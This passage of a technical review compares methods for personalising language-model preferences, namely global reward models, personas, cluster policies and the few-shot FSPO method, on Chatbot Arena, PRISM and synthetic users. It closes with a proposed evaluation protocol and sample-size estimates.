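The global model was the most accurate or tied for first in every column, and it was 8 to 12 points ahead of PAL on Chatbot Arena. The 95% confidence intervals are wide on Chatbot Arena, at about ±4 to 6 points, but under ±2 points on PRISM.

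Most of this lead may come from the difference in training data. Ryan and colleagues trained the global model on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The personalised models need several comparisons from each user, so they were trained on the filtered data, which had only 23 training users from Chatbot Arena and 280 from PRISM. A developer would face a similar problem if most people in a log had answered only once or twice. However, the developer could train a global model on everyone's comparisons and use it as the starting point for personalised models.

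The last row of the table comes closer to testing this, because its model was trained on the same unfiltered data, with a persona added for users who had enough comparisons. To write a persona, a language model generates possible reasons for some of the user's choices, keeps those that best predict the user's other choices, and summarises them in a short description. Adding personas to the global model made no clear difference. With a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.2% on Chatbot Arena and from 63.5% to 64.0% on PRISM, well within the margin of error.

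Users' earlier choices still contained useful information. When the 70-billion-parameter model judged responses without training on preferences, showing it informative examples of the user's choices raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison for users who had two to 15. Demographic details did not help this model, which was 53.9% accurate on PRISM when given them. This is a reason to be cautious about assigning people to clusters by age or country when their choices are available.

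These results are consistent with the earlier calculations, in which seven comparisons were usually too few to assign a user to a cluster reliably. The benchmark tests only reward models, so it doesn't show how the users would have rated responses from personalised policies.

### Conditioning on a few of the user's own choices

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, personalise a single policy without clusters by putting a few of the user's own comparisons in its prompt. At each training step, they draw a user, put some of that user's comparisons in the prompt, and apply the DPO loss, or the similar IPO loss, to another comparison by the same user. This trains the policy to infer what someone wants from a few comparisons, so it can adapt to a new user without further training.

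In an extended version, the policy first writes a description of the user based on the comparisons, then uses that description when it answers. The training data for this step must include a correct description of each user, which is easy to supply for synthetic users but not for real ones.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on general questions with 1,500 synthetic users. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model judge was given each user's description and compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model. The table shows how often each method won.

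| Method | Wins against the original model (%) |
|---|---|
| VPL | 67.3 |
| Pooled IPO | 72.4 |
| FSPO with DPO | 81.3 |
| FSPO with IPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with IPO and a written description | 90.3 |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9 |

Pooled IPO has no information about the user, yet it beat the original model 72.4% of the time. Much of FSPO's advantage over the original model could therefore come from preference training in general. The paper does not compare FSPO and pooled IPO head to head. If the win rates followed a single Bradley-Terry model, FSPO would beat pooled IPO about 64% of the time without the description and 78% with it. These estimates are rough because a single Bradley-Terry model can be wrong when users have different tastes. VPL did worse than pooled IPO, as it did on the benchmark of real users.

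The synthetic users were also unusually consistent. Singh and colleagues refined each user's description until a language model could use it to make firm choices, which reduced the average entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. This is equivalent to an increase from 66% to 97% in how often a user makes the same choice. A few comparisons from such a user are far more informative than a few from a typical person.

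The researchers then tested FSPO with 50 real people. Each person first chose between pairs of responses, and FSPO used these choices to answer other questions. Over 11 questions, people preferred FSPO's responses to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the same kind of responses without preference training 72% of the time. This test doesn't show how much personalisation contributed, because it didn't include a pooled policy trained on preferences. Such a policy might also have beaten the original model, as pooled IPO did 72% of the time in the synthetic test. A simple control would be to run FSPO with another participant's comparisons in the prompt. If people liked those responses equally well, the gain would come from a generally better policy rather than from personalisation.

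FSPO, like clustering, needs user identifiers and several comparisons from each person. It requires serving only one model, with a longer prompt, and doesn't assume that people fall into groups. Tests of cluster policies should therefore compare them with both an FSPO-style policy and a pooled one.

### An evaluation protocol

The following procedure would fill most of the gaps in the published comparisons:

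1. Set aside whole users before training. Divide each test user's comparisons at random into one set for placing the user and another for scoring.
2. From the same reference policy, train a pooled policy, policies for random clusters, policies for inferred clusters, and one policy that reads the user's own comparisons. Give each method the same data and the same total amount of training, and tune each on separate validation users. If possible, include a larger pooled model with as many parameters as all the cluster policies together.
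3. Place test users from the first set of comparisons only, with the rule that the finished system would use. Repeat this with none, two, five, ten and 20 comparisons per user to find out when personalisation starts to help.
4. On the second set, report accuracy and the average negative log-probability of the recorded choices, separately for contested and uncontested comparisons. A gain of 4 points on contested comparisons is only 1 point overall if they make up a quarter of the data. Use pilot data to decide which comparisons are contested, so that the test results can't influence the decision.
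5. Ask test users to choose between new responses from the pooled policy and from their own cluster's policy, in random order and without labels. For some prompts, replace their cluster's policy with another cluster's. Users should prefer their own cluster's responses to both.
6. Report the results for every cluster and for any known groups, such as countries or age bands. Train each method at least three times, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling users, because one person's answers are not independent.

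The number of test users needed depends on the smallest gain that would matter. Suppose exactly one of two policies is right on 10% of comparisons, and the developer wants to detect a 1-point difference. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 4,000 scored comparisons per group, or 250 users with 16 each. Detecting a gain as small as EM-DPO's 0.3 points on the polling questions would take about 35,000 comparisons.
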